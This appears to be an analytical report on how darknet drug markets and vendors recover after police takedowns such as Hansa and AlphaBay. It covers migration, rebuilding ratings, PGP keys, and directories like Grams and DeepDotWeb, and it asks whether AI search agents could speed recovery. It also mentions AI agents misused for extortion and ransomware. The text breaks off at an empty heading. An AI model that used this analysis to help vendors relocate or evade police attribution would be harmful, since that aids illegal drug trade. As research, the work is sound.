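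Vendors tended to move along routes that others had taken in the previous four weeks. This tendency persisted after the seizure, but its estimated strength in Ouellet and colleagues' statistical model fell from 0.67 to 0.34. They had expected it to grow stronger, as nervous vendors copied people they trusted. Vendors could apparently learn where to go by watching each other both before and after the takedown, so a search tool would again have less to add.

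The team also contacted 360 vendors for interviews. One completed the interview and another completed part of it, so their answers are only anecdotal. One said they had several backup shops and expected customers to find them easily. The other said they had joined a leading market early, after which almost every other market waived the deposit it normally required from new vendors. A good standing on one market can therefore make it cheaper to open on the next, even if the ratings don't transfer.

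### Fentanyl vendors in 2019

Successive closures may have a larger effect than a single one. Roderic Broadhurst and colleagues at the Australian National University examined this in *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, which tracked 12 large markets throughout 2019. They identified more than 4,100 opioid vendors, according to Area News.

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research reveals the impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability* describes how opioid listings changed as three markets closed. Dream closed first, voluntarily. Its vendors spread to other markets, and the total number of opioid listings rose. Police then closed Wall Street, which had carried most of the fentanyl listings, and vendors moved again. Total opioid listings fell significantly only after police closed Berlusconi, another large market that had grown as others disappeared.

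The Institute takes this as support for sustained police action. That is plausible, since each closure left vendors with fewer large markets to move to. But it is a single sequence of events, and Berlusconi may have had more opioid listings by then than the markets that closed before it. Most of the effects were also short-lived.

Some vendors stopped selling fentanyl and offered other opioids or other drugs instead. A study that counted only fentanyl vendors would treat them as missing, though they were still in business. Prices rose after these closures, whereas Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found no increase after Operation Onymous. The difference may mean that fentanyl sellers were harder to replace than sellers of drugs in general.

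### Starting again without a rating

The best available measurement of how long a reputation takes to rebuild comes from sellers who moved from Evolution to Agora. They had to open new accounts and start again with no ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert compared the price of each item, meaning one seller's offer of one drug in one quantity, before and after the move. They used the prices of sellers who hadn't moved to account for market-wide changes.

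The sellers who moved were among the best rated on Evolution. Those who sold cannabis had an average rating of 99.7 out of 100 in the month before the closure, compared with 97.6 for the market's other cannabis sellers. In the month after the closure, the movers' most common ratings were between 93 and 93.5, which put a seller in the bottom 15% because buyers on these markets rarely leave bad reviews.

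Prices fell gradually and were lowest after seven to nine weeks, when they were up to 9% below what they would otherwise have been. For cocaine, the largest drop was about 13%. The difference in prices disappeared after 12 to 13 weeks. Ratings were lowest immediately after the move and recovered over the same three months. Prices may have taken longer to reach their lowest point because sellers started by asking for their old prices and reduced them when too few people ordered.

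Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that the lower prices cost each seller $2,900 over twelve weeks if each review represents one sale, or $4,800 using their own estimate of sales. They also estimate that a 1% higher rating raises prices by about 1%, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to an effect twice as large.

Other research on ratings and prices is mixed. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review in which about 41% of earlier studies found that a good reputation had no effect or a negative effect on prices. The result for Evolution's sellers may be more reliable than many of these because the closure reset ratings for a reason unrelated to the sellers' conduct. However, it comes from a single closure and a small number of returning sellers.

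Lost orders may have cost these sellers much more than lower prices did. According to the article, they received about 40 new reviews a week per seller before the closure, and 210 per seller in the twelve weeks afterwards, or 17.5 a week. On Eschenbaum and Liebert's assumption that a typical order was 7 grams at $36.50 a gram, the missing orders would be worth more than $5,000 a week per seller. But the size of this loss is uncertain, because the article also reports that the rate of sales didn't change after the move, and Agora was often offline in those months, which may have reduced how many reviews the researchers could record.

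The three months refer to average scores and prices, but any seller who had been trading for more than a few months will take longer to get back to the old number of reviews. A cautious buyer may trust a seller with 500 perfect reviews more than one with 50, even though both have the same average.

These results set a rough limit on the price losses an AI search agent could prevent for returning sellers. If an agent had shown every buyer on Agora a returning seller's complete Evolution record from the first day, and every buyer had believed it, each seller would have avoided a loss of $2,900 to $4,800, by Eschenbaum and Liebert's estimates. Any recovered orders would add to that. Only the tenth of sellers who moved anyway would benefit, unless the prospect of keeping their reputation persuaded others to join them.

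### When a reputation can move with its owner

A vendor can use a PGP key to carry a reputation to a new market only if somebody has kept the old ratings together with the old public key. The vendor must also be willing to use the old key, and buyers or the new market's administrators must check the signature and give weight to the earlier record.

Evolution's sellers had to rebuild their reputations on Agora even though they could be identified. Eschenbaum and Liebert could recognise them by their keys, so buyers could have done the same. Grams, a now-closed search engine for darknet markets, also kept a database of vendors at the time. Even so, the sellers' prices fell, and their ratings took about three months to recover. An ordinary newcomer took about 100 days to become established, so being recognisable seems to have saved these top sellers little time.

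That comparison probably makes keys look less useful than they are. The newcomers' average improves partly because bad sellers drop out, so new vendors as a group appear to build a reputation faster than any one of them does. There is also no comparison group of good sellers who moved to Agora without their keys. Eschenbaum and Liebert conclude only that at least part of a reputation does not transfer between markets.

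A key should help most with regular customers, who already know the vendor. Some of the studies that Holtkamp and colleagues discuss found that ratings matter most for attracting first-time buyers and stop mattering once a buyer and seller have an established relationship. A vendor who depends on regulars could recover quickly if those customers can find the new shop, while one who depends on strangers also needs the old ratings.

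Markets have since made it easier for vendors to carry over their reputations. Ouellet and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Ladegaard found that many markets adopted systems for verifying vendors' identities after a major police operation. More directories of open markets also appeared. Three months may therefore be too long an estimate for a well-known vendor today, but no later study has repeated the price measurements to check.

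Being recognisable is also a risk after a takedown, because the signature that reassures buyers ties the new shop to whatever police found on the old market's servers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni suggest that some vendors judged that the danger of keeping their old name outweighed the profit they could still make from it. A vendor who gives up both name and key, as some did after Hansa, breaks the visible link but has no earlier record to show new buyers.

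## Why did the Hansa operation do more damage than closing AlphaBay?

AlphaBay's closure left its users looking for another market. The Hansa operation also gave them a reason to distrust whichever market they found, because Dutch police had secretly run Hansa for about four weeks before closing it. After police revealed this, more vendors with no traceable past opened accounts elsewhere, and users suspected that the next popular market was also a police trap. The extra damage was to trust and reputation, and the evidence for it is weaker than accounts of the operation often suggest. Total trade still returned to its earlier level within a month.

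### Operation Bayonet

Researchers usually call the whole operation Bayonet, although that was only the American half's name and the Dutch half was called GraveSac. The Dutch investigation began with a tip about the location of Hansa's server. About a year later it led to the arrest of the market's administrators in Germany, and Dutch police took over running the market.

| Date in 2017 | What police did | What users knew |
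|---|---|---|
| 20 June | Dutch police took over Hansa | Nothing |
| 5 July | A US-led operation seized AlphaBay's servers, and Thai police arrested its alleged founder | AlphaBay was offline |
| 13 July | No public statement on Hansa | News reports linked the founder's arrest and death in custody to a police operation |
| 20 July | Police closed Hansa and announced both operations | Police had been watching trade on Hansa |

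The takeover date of 20 June comes from KrebsOnSecurity's (2017) interview with the Dutch investigators. Police said they had controlled Hansa for 27 days, but 20 June to 20 July is 30 days.

Police had announced earlier takedowns, but this time they said nothing about AlphaBay for two weeks, and many of its users moved to Hansa. Europol's director, quoted in Fortune (2017), said both had been among the three largest darknet markets.

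Running Hansa gave police more information than seizing its server would have. Van Wegberg and Verburgh report that the Dutch team switched off encryption for personal messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses. Police passed about 10,000 foreign addresses to Europol and reported more than 500 Dutch ones to couriers and postal services, which could then stop the deliveries, according to DutchNews.nl (2017).

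The same report gives an average of 1,000 orders a day and a total of more than 50,000 transactions under police control. Spread over 27 days, that total is about 1,850 a day. Either orders rose sharply after AlphaBay closed, or "orders" and "transactions" refer to different things.

The announcement on 20 July caused panic among buyers and vendors, the Associated Press (2017) reported, and Reddit filled with questions about outstanding orders.

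### Where Dream Market's new vendors came from

After Hansa closed, the largest market left was Dream Market. Van Wegberg and Verburgh copied its forum every day and used the registration date and vendor status on each member's page to list the 220 vendors who joined between 1 July and 1 September 2017. They then looked up each vendor in Grams, the search engine for vendors, to find accounts on other markets with the same name or PGP key.

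| Earlier accounts found | Share of new vendors | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% | 110 |
| Hansa only | 2% | 4 |
| Both | 8% | 17 |
| None | 40% | 89 |

The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40%, but this is probably a mistake. Its chart shows 50%, which fits the 131 vendors whom van Wegberg and Verburgh traced to either market, whereas a 40% share would mean a total of about 110. An earlier version of the study, *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market* by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, covered 195 vendors and also put AlphaBay's share at 50%.

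Van Wegberg and Verburgh were struck by how few vendors came from Hansa. They infer that many Hansa vendors either stayed away or started again under identities that nobody could link to their old ones. They compare a vendor who starts again this way to a Michelin-starred restaurant that moves to another city and changes its name, website and phone number.

But Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so few vendors would have come from it in any case. *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (Dissent, 2017) cites a Europol count of more than 350,000 illicit items across the two markets. Hansa had almost 40,000 advertisements, or about one in nine. About 21 of the 131 traced vendors, or one in six, had sold on Hansa, including those who had also sold on AlphaBay. By this rough comparison, Hansa's vendors weren't obviously underrepresented. However, some of the 17 who had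 used both markets may have been AlphaBay vendors who joined Hansa only in July, which would make the number of established Hansa vendors smaller.

### Changed names and keys

Most of the traced vendors made no visible effort to hide who they were. On Dream Market, 66% kept the same name and key. Another 20% had changed their key, 8% their name and 6% both. Van Wegberg and Verburgh could still identify a handful of the vendors who had changed both, because those vendors had made some other mistake, such as registering the new key with an old email address.

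The earlier version of the study puts the share who took no precautions at 54%, which would suggest much more alarm, but it apparently counts some people twice. It lists 26% who changed their key, 14% who changed their name and 6% who did both, and adds these as separate groups. If the first two figures already include the 6%, then 20% changed only their key, 8% changed only their name and 6% changed both. That leaves 66% who changed nothing, as in the later paper.

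The 89 vendors with no earlier record could be real newcomers or old vendors with new identities. The share of Dream Market's new vendors who had changed their name or key could therefore be anywhere from about 20%, if all 89 were newcomers, to about 61%, if all were old vendors.

A comparison with the months before the operation would help, but van Wegberg and Verburgh don't give one. New vendors join markets all the time, and perhaps 40% of those who joined in May also had no earlier record. Publicity about AlphaBay could also have attracted newcomers.

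The timing is better evidence. Vendors from AlphaBay arrived in large numbers right after it closed, and few more came after late July. Around 22 July, just after police announced that they had been running Hansa, the number of vendors from Hansa stopped growing, while the number with no earlier record kept rising. This is what one would expect if vendors had abandoned their old identities.

Parts of this pattern have other explanations. Most people who move after a closure do so quickly, so arrivals from AlphaBay would have slowed by late July anyway. Name changes among the traced vendors also levelled off after Hansa closed, so many of these vendors were already being careful before they knew about the police operation there. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suggest that vendors then took the more drastic step of starting over completely. Another possible explanation is that vendors with changed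 names stopped arriving because the migration from AlphaBay had ended.

The earlier version reports that no vendors registered on 22 and 23 July. New vendors averaged about four a day, so two days in a row without any are unlikely to be chance. Fear may have kept vendors away, but an outage could have had the same effect, since Dream Market went offline several times that month.

Police also revealed their role in both closures on the same day. The study can't show whether a former AlphaBay vendor who opened a clean account on 25 July was reacting to the news about Hansa, to official confirmation that police had AlphaBay's servers, or to the loss of two large markets in 15 days.

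### Whether buyers relied more on top ratings

Distrust can also affect buyers' choices, since those who can't tell which vendors are genuine have a reason to favour the ones with the best records. Chua (2021) therefore measured distrust by the extra revenue that top-rated vendors earn. Five-star vendors' revenue premium over four-star vendors rose by 32.5 percentage points after covert police control, but did not rise after an ordinary closure.

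This adds to the vendor counts, which can't rule out disruption alone as the cause, because any closure disrupts supply and sends people to new markets. If the gap widens only after police have secretly run a market, that explanation is less likely.

The measure assumes that buyers trust five-star vendors more than four-star ones. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) gives some reason to doubt this. Cuevas and Christin could predict vendors' success quite well from public data, but reputation signals on their own added little to the prediction. They also conclude that reputation systems have become less effective. Buyers may still rely on ratings more when they are frightened, even if ratings predict little in normal times.

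The comparison also depends on which vendors are in each group before and after. Suppose five-star vendors sell an average of $1,400 a week and four-star vendors $1,000, a gap of 40%. After a closure, newly arrived vendors who sell only $300 a week make up a quarter of the four-star group. The group's average falls to $825, and the gap grows to about 70% although no buyer has changed their habits. Following the same vendors throughout would avoid this problem but leave out people who had abandoned their old accounts, who are among the most important cases after a covert operation.

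The revenue figures are a smaller concern. Stinenbosch (2019) checked estimates made from public pages against a seized market's database and found them accurate enough to identify the prominent vendors. Errors in the estimates would distort the gap only if they affected five-star and four-star vendors differently, or if they changed after the closure.

### What users wrote on Reddit

Bradley and Stringhini (2019), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, read discussions on two Reddit forums about darknet markets. They compared 1–12 July, when AlphaBay was offline without explanation, with the period from 13 July onward, when news of the police operation began to spread.

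In the first period, users blamed an exit scam in nearly half of the comments about why AlphaBay closed. Others pointed out that withdrawals had worked normally until the end, which would be odd if the administrators were about to steal the money. People mostly complained about lost money. Of 132 comments about whether to keep trading, two were from users who said they would leave for good and seven were from users who said they would take a break.

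Users recommended Hansa more than any other market, and only three comments explicitly expressed dislike for it. People praised its interface and its payment system, in which no single party could release the money. Hansa seemed a sensible choice to users trying to protect themselves against another theft by administrators, but its payment system did not stop police from reading their messages.

The number of comments then rose from 17,829 to 27,803 in the week beginning 13 July, compared with an average of 8,420. Among people describing losses, the share who mentioned money fell from over 60% to 13%, and many more worried about what police now knew. Some said that losing their data was worse than losing their cryptocurrency.

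In about 85% of the comments that stated a decision, the writer planned to continue trading. In the other 15% or so, writers talked of leaving or taking a break, about twice the 7% who had done so before. Many of those who planned to continue set conditions, such as making only small purchases or buying directly from vendors they already trusted instead of through a market.

The rise from 7% to 15% is weak evidence about Hansa in particular, because the second period includes a week in which Hansa was still open and users still recommended it. The figures also count comments rather than people. Frightened users may have deleted their accounts without commenting, and many commenters may never have bought or sold on a darknet market. Bradley and Stringhini warn that they couldn't check whether commenters were telling the truth.

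Users' posts about choosing another market are more useful. Hansa had been the most recommended replacement for AlphaBay, and some users concluded that police had deliberately steered people there. By the same logic, whichever market people recommended next could also be a trap. Dream Market was the largest, but it kept going offline and users feared an exit scam. The alternatives had too few vendors and products. Bradley and Stringhini list ten markets that users brought up, but users had trouble agreeing on one they could recommend.

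### Trade recovered all the same

Most of the figures for total activity show no lasting collapse. Sales rebounded quickly in Dittus's data, though those data end soon after Hansa closed. Dream Market's forum gained about 20 new users a day in the first half of 2017 and more than 60 a day from July.

The number of listings on other markets grew too. IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost* reports an increase from 14,914 to 17,816 on one market and increases of more than 20% on two others. Only a weapons market shrank, by 37.8%. In a joint report after the takedowns, the EU's drugs agency and Europol also expected online drug sellers to adapt quickly, and neither had much reason to play down a police success.

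In most of the forum comments on whether the operation would stop people from using the markets, users expected it to fail, often citing the markets' recovery after earlier takedowns. In about 19%, users considered it a success.

Trade can recover while trust stays low, because each buyer needs only one vendor they are willing to pay. If half of a market's buyers move their orders from vendors they no longer trust to a few with excellent records, total sales stay the same, but the other vendors lose at least half of their customers. This shift could show up in the revenue gap that Chua measured, but it would not show up in a chart of weekly sales.

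Some of the effect may also not show up in market data. If buyers and vendors moved to private deals, as some forum users proposed, recorded sales would fall even if drug use did not. Well-rated vendors from Evolution needed three months to rebuild their ratings, but Van Wegberg and Verburgh followed vendors for only about six weeks after Hansa closed. They could therefore see vendors starting over but not how those vendors fared.

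The Hansa operation probably damaged the reputations of at least some vendors more than a simple closure would have. There is no good evidence that it reduced total trade for longer.

### Why finding more markets would not remove the doubt

After an ordinary closure, users want to know which markets are open, which are busy and where familiar vendors have gone, and they can find all of this out by looking. After Hansa, they also wanted to know whether police were running the market they had found, and they could not have learned that from anything visible on the site.

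Hansa had passed every check that users normally made. It was busy and well liked, its payment system worked, and people on independent forums recommended it. Police deliberately kept it that way. On the day it closed, a few people complained about trouble withdrawing money, but none of the comments Bradley and Stringhini read had predicted the closure.

After the Hansa operation, a market's popularity stopped being reassuring, because police might have chosen to run it for that reason. Suppose ten markets are open and users think there is a 20% chance that police are running one of them. If police chose at random, each market has a 2% chance of being the one they run. If police chose the market that most people would move to, that market has a 20% chance and the others have none. A recommendation therefore makes a market look more dangerous. Finding five more small markets doesn't change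 the 20%, and small markets have few vendors and operators who may be more likely to disappear with users' money.

Buyers face a similar problem with individual vendors. A PGP signature is meant to protect them against ordinary impostors, who became more common after AlphaBay closed. It can't show whether the vendor has been arrested or whether police have taken the key along with the vendor's computer.

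Reading more could even have added to the doubt. One forum user claimed to have heard from a former Hansa employee that the operation was bigger than anyone assumed, and others said that police already controlled Dream Market. An AI search agent could have collected these claims in minutes and shown which ones came from the same source. But it could not have checked whether they were true, because the people who knew were police officers, who had good reason to keep quiet.

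If a market runs for months and none of its users are arrested, that is some evidence that it is genuine, but police can take years to act on what they collect. In late 2016, police in several countries contacted suspected darknet buyers in an operation called Hyperion. Many of those who described it on Reddit said the police knew about purchases they had made before 2014. After the Hansa takeover, US and Dutch police used data from the market to visit suspected buyers, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration. A user who waited a month after July 2017 and heard of no arrests would have learned very little about whether the next market was safe.

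## What part have search tools, including AI, played so far?

Darknet users had search tools about ten years before AI agents. The best-known was Grams, and vendors on the markets it covered sold considerably more after it opened. No published study appears to have measured whether losing such a tool slows trade or migration. There is little evidence so far of AI use in the drug trade, and most of it concerns advertising. That is only weak evidence that AI search is rare, because using an agent to look for a market leaves little for outsiders to see.

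### Four places to look for a market

| Tool | What users could find there | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Grams | Products and vendors across several markets | Its operators closed it in December 2017 |
| r/DarkNetMarkets, a Reddit forum | Questions, warnings and news from other users | Reddit banned it in March 2018 |
| DeepDotWeb | Links to markets, reviews, tutorials and police news | The FBI seized it in 2019 |
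| Dread | Discussion among users and messages from markets | It opened in February 2018 and has had long outages |

The search engine Grams opened in April 2014. According to Reason (2014), its anonymous creator built it in two weeks after noticing that people on forums constantly asked which market sold a product and which vendor was reliable. Buyers could search several markets at once for a product, or look up a vendor to see the markets where that person sold, their PGP keys and their recent reviews. After a takedown, the vendor lookup could help a buyer find the same vendor on a market that was still open.

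DeepDotWeb simply published links to darknet markets on the open web. The Reddit forum had almost 160,000 readers when Reddit banned it, Motherboard reported. Dread had opened the month before in response to Reddit's tightening rules, according to the *Dread* profile by the security firm Searchlight Cyber.

These tools are the closest precedent for an AI search agent, but none of them did everything an agent might do. Grams displayed what the markets published about vendors, but users had to interpret it themselves. Forum users argued about which markets were about to disappear, but people had to read those arguments to use them. An agent could read both the vendor information and the forums, then suggest an answer.

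### Sales after Grams opened

Lu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *How Search Engine Impacts Market Structure*, compared five markets that Grams covered with five it didn't. They used Branwen's copies of the sites from December 2013 to October 2014 and counted each review as one sale. They matched 92 vendors on the uncovered markets with 166 similar vendors on the covered ones, excluding vendors who sold on both types.

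The method compares sales growth in the two groups. Suppose vendors on markets Grams covered go from 10 sales a week to 24, while the others go from 10 to 12. Sales have grown by a factor of 2.4 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so the method attributes a doubling to Grams.

By this method, Grams raised the weekly sales of the vendors it covered by about 88%. Vendors whose sales were already above the median gained about 164%, and the rest gained about 39%. The bigger vendors' advantage was concentrated in drugs with greater health or legal risks, and they didn't cut prices more than smaller vendors. Lu and colleagues conclude that buyers used the search engine to find vendors they could trust. They also found that bigger vendors benefited from offering a wider range of popular products.

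The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because the two groups of markets were so different. The study's averages imply that each covered market had about 6,500 sales a week over the whole period, while the others had fewer than 300. When Lu and colleagues compared whole markets instead of matched vendors, they estimated that sales rose to more than eight times their earlier number, with a 95% confidence interval of about two to forty times. A search page alone is unlikely to have caused that increase, so the covered markets were probably growing for other reasons too.

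Grams also opened just as total trade was starting to recover from the theft on Silk Road 2, which makes its effect harder to isolate. In the vendor comparison, Lu and colleagues allowed for a separate growth trend on each market and found no significant difference between the matched groups before April, so the result is less likely to reflect existing trends alone. But if the large markets began to grow faster that spring for some other reason, that growth would still be included in the estimated effect of Grams.

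The study doesn't cover recovery from a takedown. Lu and colleagues ended their data on 31 October 2014, five days before Operation Onymous, to keep the police operation from affecting the results. The 88% figure therefore applies to a search tool introduced while the markets were open.

Grams then stayed open through Operation Onymous, Evolution's exit scam and the closures of AlphaBay and Hansa, so the recoveries researchers measured after those events already include whatever help it gave. An AI agent that only made vendors as easy to look up as Grams did would therefore probably have done little to shorten the three months Evolution's best sellers needed to rebuild their ratings.

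### The orders that came through DeepDotWeb

DeepDotWeb's operators earned commissions on the links they published. Each link contained a code that identified DeepDotWeb. When someone used the link to open an account on a market, the market paid DeepDotWeb a share of what it earned from that person's purchases.

These payments left unusually good evidence of how many customers came through a directory. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Administrators of DeepDotWeb Indicted for Money Laundering Conspiracy* (2019), prosecutors alleged that about 23.6% of all orders completed on AlphaBay came from accounts created through DeepDotWeb's links. The local US attorney said 40% of all Hansa users came through the site, according to TribLive.

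AlphaBay would not necessarily have lost 23.6% of its orders without DeepDotWeb, because some people had already decided to join and used the link for convenience. If half of those orders came from people who would have found the market anyway, the site was responsible for about 12%. The 23.6% also includes every later order from a customer who clicked the link once, even orders made long after the customer had stopped needing a directory.

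The figure could also be too low as a measure of the site's influence, because it leaves out anyone who read a review on DeepDotWeb and then got the address from a friend.

Between November 2014 and April 2019, the markets paid DeepDotWeb about 8,155 bitcoins for referrals, worth $8.4 million at the time. One of its two operators later agreed to forfeit that amount, according to a Justice Department statement republished by ccinfo.nl. Market administrators could see how much each referred customer spent and kept paying, which suggests that at least some of these customers were new to the markets.

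According to a U.S. Department of Justice chart, DeepDotWeb was also a top result for simple web searches about buying drugs online. A newcomer could therefore get from an ordinary search engine to a darknet market in two steps. An AI agent limited to the open web could have found the same page.

DeepDotWeb received commissions from markets it reviewed, so it had a financial interest in sending people to them. An AI search agent that treated those reviews as independent advice would have passed on advertising.

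### Whether losing a directory slowed trade

Grams, the Reddit forum and DeepDotWeb all disappeared within about a year and a half. If users depended on them, migration after later closures should have become slower or more scattered. No published study appears to have tested this.

Bancroft writes that police and Reddit "hampered" the flow of information around the markets when they closed DeepDotWeb and the forum. The security firm Flashpoint expected in 2019 that new customers might have a little trouble finding markets. NUS Computing's *The Dark Side of Discovery* (2025), an article about the Grams study from the university where two of the study's researchers work, argues that shutting down such search services could make illegal trade slower and riskier. That is plausible, but the study measured what happened when Grams opened, not when it closed.

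Closing a search tool may have a smaller effect than opening one. Buyers who had found a good vendor through Grams could keep buying from them after it closed. Other people also built replacements. Dark Reading reports that Grams closed because the data had become hard to collect and the site a burden to maintain, and that another search engine later took on a similar role. Reddit's users could move to Dread straight away because it was already open.

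Use of the markets kept growing in at least one survey. In the Global Drug Survey, cited by Bancroft, the share of respondents who had obtained drugs from the darknet in the past year rose from 4.7% in 2014 to 15% in 2020. The survey recruits volunteers online, so these aren't population figures, but they make it unlikely that losing the directories caused a large, lasting fall in use. Use might have grown faster had the directories stayed open, and annual figures can't show whether users took days or weeks to regroup after a closure.

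Forum posts give a closer view of the days after a closure. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019), one of the few studies to compare several market forums at once, examined posts from the summer of 2017. Posts about AlphaBay and Hansa peaked on the day each market closed, and posts about Dream Market peaked a week after Hansa's closure. That is close to the six days ElBahrawy and colleagues found users took to gather on a new market. The posts may have guided people there, or people may have posted because they had already arrived. Many of the people posting were also worried about the police.

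Relying on a few directories also creates risks. Market addresses can change as often as every hour, according to the security firm Flare's *Major Hack Jeopardizes Future of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2021), and most users get the current ones from one or two directories they trust. In spring 2021 an attacker hacked directories as part of a large phishing campaign, which used imitations of real sites to steal from users. An AI agent that relied on a hacked directory would give users the wrong address faster, and perhaps with more apparent confidence.

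Attackers have flooded Dread with traffic since soon after it opened, at times making it almost unusable. Its chief administrator says the attackers want to extort money from the markets that use it to communicate with customers. Researchers could test whether search tools matter by comparing how quickly users regrouped after market closures when Dread was working and when it was down, although there may be too few closures for a clear result.

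### AI in the drug trade

TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) scores crime involving cryptocurrency at 54 out of 100 for its use of AI, up from 28 in 2024. Of the crimes it covers, TRM places scams at the most advanced stage of AI adoption, hacking and ransomware in the middle, and drugs and darknet markets at the earliest.

TRM rates each type of crime from 0 to 100 on three things:

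- **Prevalence:** the share of known activity that involves AI.
- **Breadth:** how many stages of the crime involve AI, from choosing targets to turning the proceeds into cash.
- **Sophistication:** how advanced the use is, from generated text and pictures to systems that act on their own.

The index combines the three ratings into a weighted score, but its description of the method doesn't give the weights. Its experts judge the level of AI use where they can't measure it directly. The index is therefore more useful for ranking types of crime than for measuring how much criminals use AI. A score of 54 doesn't mean that 54% of these crimes involve AI, and the rise from 28 doesn't mean that use has almost doubled.

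TRM sells investigation software to police forces and banks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that criminals are adopting AI quickly. That makes its low rating for drugs more believable.

Most of the AI uses TRM found in the drug trade are in marketing. Vendors use AI to generate logos and product pictures, and buyers complained about one vendor whose pictures didn't match the drugs that arrived. Some buyers now warn that a photograph no longer proves a vendor has the goods. TRM considers it plausible that vendors also use AI to manage orders, set prices or analyse customers' comments, but it hasn't confirmed this.

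Buyers also warn one another about markets that look AI-built, which they consider insecure. This doesn't necessarily mean they distrust AI search. A buyer might refuse to send money to a market with AI-written code and still ask a chatbot which markets other people recommend.

The closest thing to an AI search agent that TRM found is a darknet search site that has added a chat assistant and image generation, with fewer restrictions than mainstream services. TRM doesn't report how many people use the assistant or how often its answers are right. It also doesn't make clear whether the assistant can compare vendors across markets or only answer questions in a chat window.

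There is better evidence that people use chatbots to check whether something is a scam. Mentions of AI in the scam reports TRM collected have risen about 25-fold since 2022. Roughly half of the increase came from scams that used AI, and the rest from victims who had used tools such as ChatGPT to investigate a scam they had already encountered. Buyers who lose their usual market must also tell real sites from fakes. But the reports don't show whether the chatbots answered correctly, and chatbots are much less likely to refuse a victim who asks about a scam than someone who asks about a drug market.

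### What police and AI developers have reported

Europol's 2026 assessment gives two different impressions of how far criminals use AI agents. In the chapter on online fraud, Europol describes agents as a "developing driver for crime". In the outlook, it writes that cybercriminals have already begun to use agents that can carry out whole operations with little human involvement. Both could be true if there have been a few early cases but most criminals still use simpler tools.

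The sections on dark web markets and on AI in Europol's assessment don't mention anyone using AI to find a market. They describe the dark web as an important source of language models built or altered to remove safety restrictions. Such a model might answer questions that a mainstream one would refuse, but it would still need search tools to follow a migration. The assessment is based mainly on investigations from 2025, so it may miss more recent uses.

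AI developers can see some misuse that police can't, because people type their requests into the developers' own services. TRM relays several of these cases. Anthropic found that someone had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It also found a seller offering ready-made ransomware for $400 to $1,200. Google identified malware that rewrites its own code to avoid detection. It also identified an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and believes someone used AI to develop the attack.

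All of these cases involve computer crime. TRM chose them to illustrate its chapters on hacking and ransomware, so they provide little evidence of what else the developers have found. Its chapter on drugs cites no case from a developer.

Another case shows that agents can already handle long criminal tasks. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attack in which an AI agent did all the technical work after gaining access, from exploring the network to encrypting the files. But the victim had no reliable way to pay. Similarly, a drug vendor whose agent set up a new shop within hours would still need customers.

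### Chatbots and sellers on the open web

A simpler test of AI search would be to ask ordinary chatbots where to buy a prescription drug or place a bet, and count how often they name an unlicensed pharmacy or casino. This would measure a risk to the public, but the results would apply only partly to darknet markets.

Unlicensed pharmacies and casinos often advertise on the open web, where a chatbot with a search tool can find them. It may recommend one without detecting that the seller has no licence. A chatbot is more likely to refuse a request for a darknet market, because the request is more obviously about something illegal. An ordinary search tool also can't reach most of the relevant pages. A chatbot that recommends unlicensed pharmacies could therefore still be of little use to a vendor after a takedown.

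A chatbot that checks official pharmacy registers might never name an illegal pharmacy, but still summarise a public forum thread about where users of a closed darknet market had moved. Checking a register wouldn't prevent this, because there is no register of licensed darknet markets.

### What a lack of reported cases can show

AI search might leave fewer traces than other uses of AI. Buyers can see AI-generated pictures in a shop, but they can't see whether the vendor used an agent to choose the market. The payments look the same on the blockchain either way, and TRM relies partly on blockchain data. TRM's scoring also covers AI use in targeting, deception, execution, laundering and cashing out, none of which clearly includes finding a new place to trade.

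Developers could detect some searches, but only on their own services. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends the developer no data. Even on a developer's service, a question about which markets have closed could come from a journalist, a researcher or a worried parent. Developers also have no obligation to publish every case they find.

Real use of AI agents could easily go unreported. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 vendors use them to find a new market after a takedown. Developers detect 1% of these vendors, or ten, and publish one in every 50 cases they detect. The expected number of published cases is 0.2, so most likely none would be published.

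The lack of cases is better evidence against widespread, open use. If agents had become a standard way to regroup, vendors would probably recommend them to one another on forums, and sellers would advertise them as they do ransomware kits. Researchers and police read those forums, and TRM found little beyond marketing tools and one search assistant. Darknet users therefore probably do not yet routinely use AI search to recover from a closure, though some individuals may well do so.

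Seized computers and phones could provide more direct evidence than forums or developers' reports. They may contain saved conversations with an AI model, and the dates would show whether a vendor was searching for a market in the days after a closure. But this evidence would cover only people the police had caught, who may be less careful than the rest.

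## Which steps could a search agent shorten, and who else would gain?

An AI search agent could shorten the first stage of recovery, the days after a closure when users work out what happened and choose another market. It could do much less for vendors who have to earn new ratings, which takes months. Impostors could also use AI to produce more convincing fakes, and police could use it to connect a vendor's new account to the old one. Nobody has measured how long each step of recovery takes with and without an agent, so the durations in the following examples are assumptions.

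### Where information is the obstacle

Recovery has up to six stages. Proving identity and rebuilding ratings apply mainly to vendors.

| Stage | Is missing information the obstacle? |
|---|---|
| Learning of the closure | Briefly. Users see at once that the site is down, but may not know why |
| Finding alternatives | Partly. Forums and directories usually mention the main ones |
| Judging whether an alternative is genuine | Yes, but the facts that would settle it are often secret |
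| Proving identity | No. A vendor either still has the old PGP key or doesn't |
| Rebuilding ratings | Mostly no. New ratings require new orders |
| Restoring payment and delivery | No. Vendors need stock and money, and parcels take as long as before |

An agent helps most when useful information is public but scattered over many pages. For example, it could check whether people on several independent forums had warned about a site. That might have protected some users from the fake versions of Archetyp, although the agent couldn't have warned them that Abacus would vanish a few weeks later.

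An agent can't help a vendor earn new ratings faster, but it could find old ratings that a directory has kept. How much this helps the vendor depends heavily on whether buyers on the new market give weight to ratings earned on the old one.

### What ten times faster search would save

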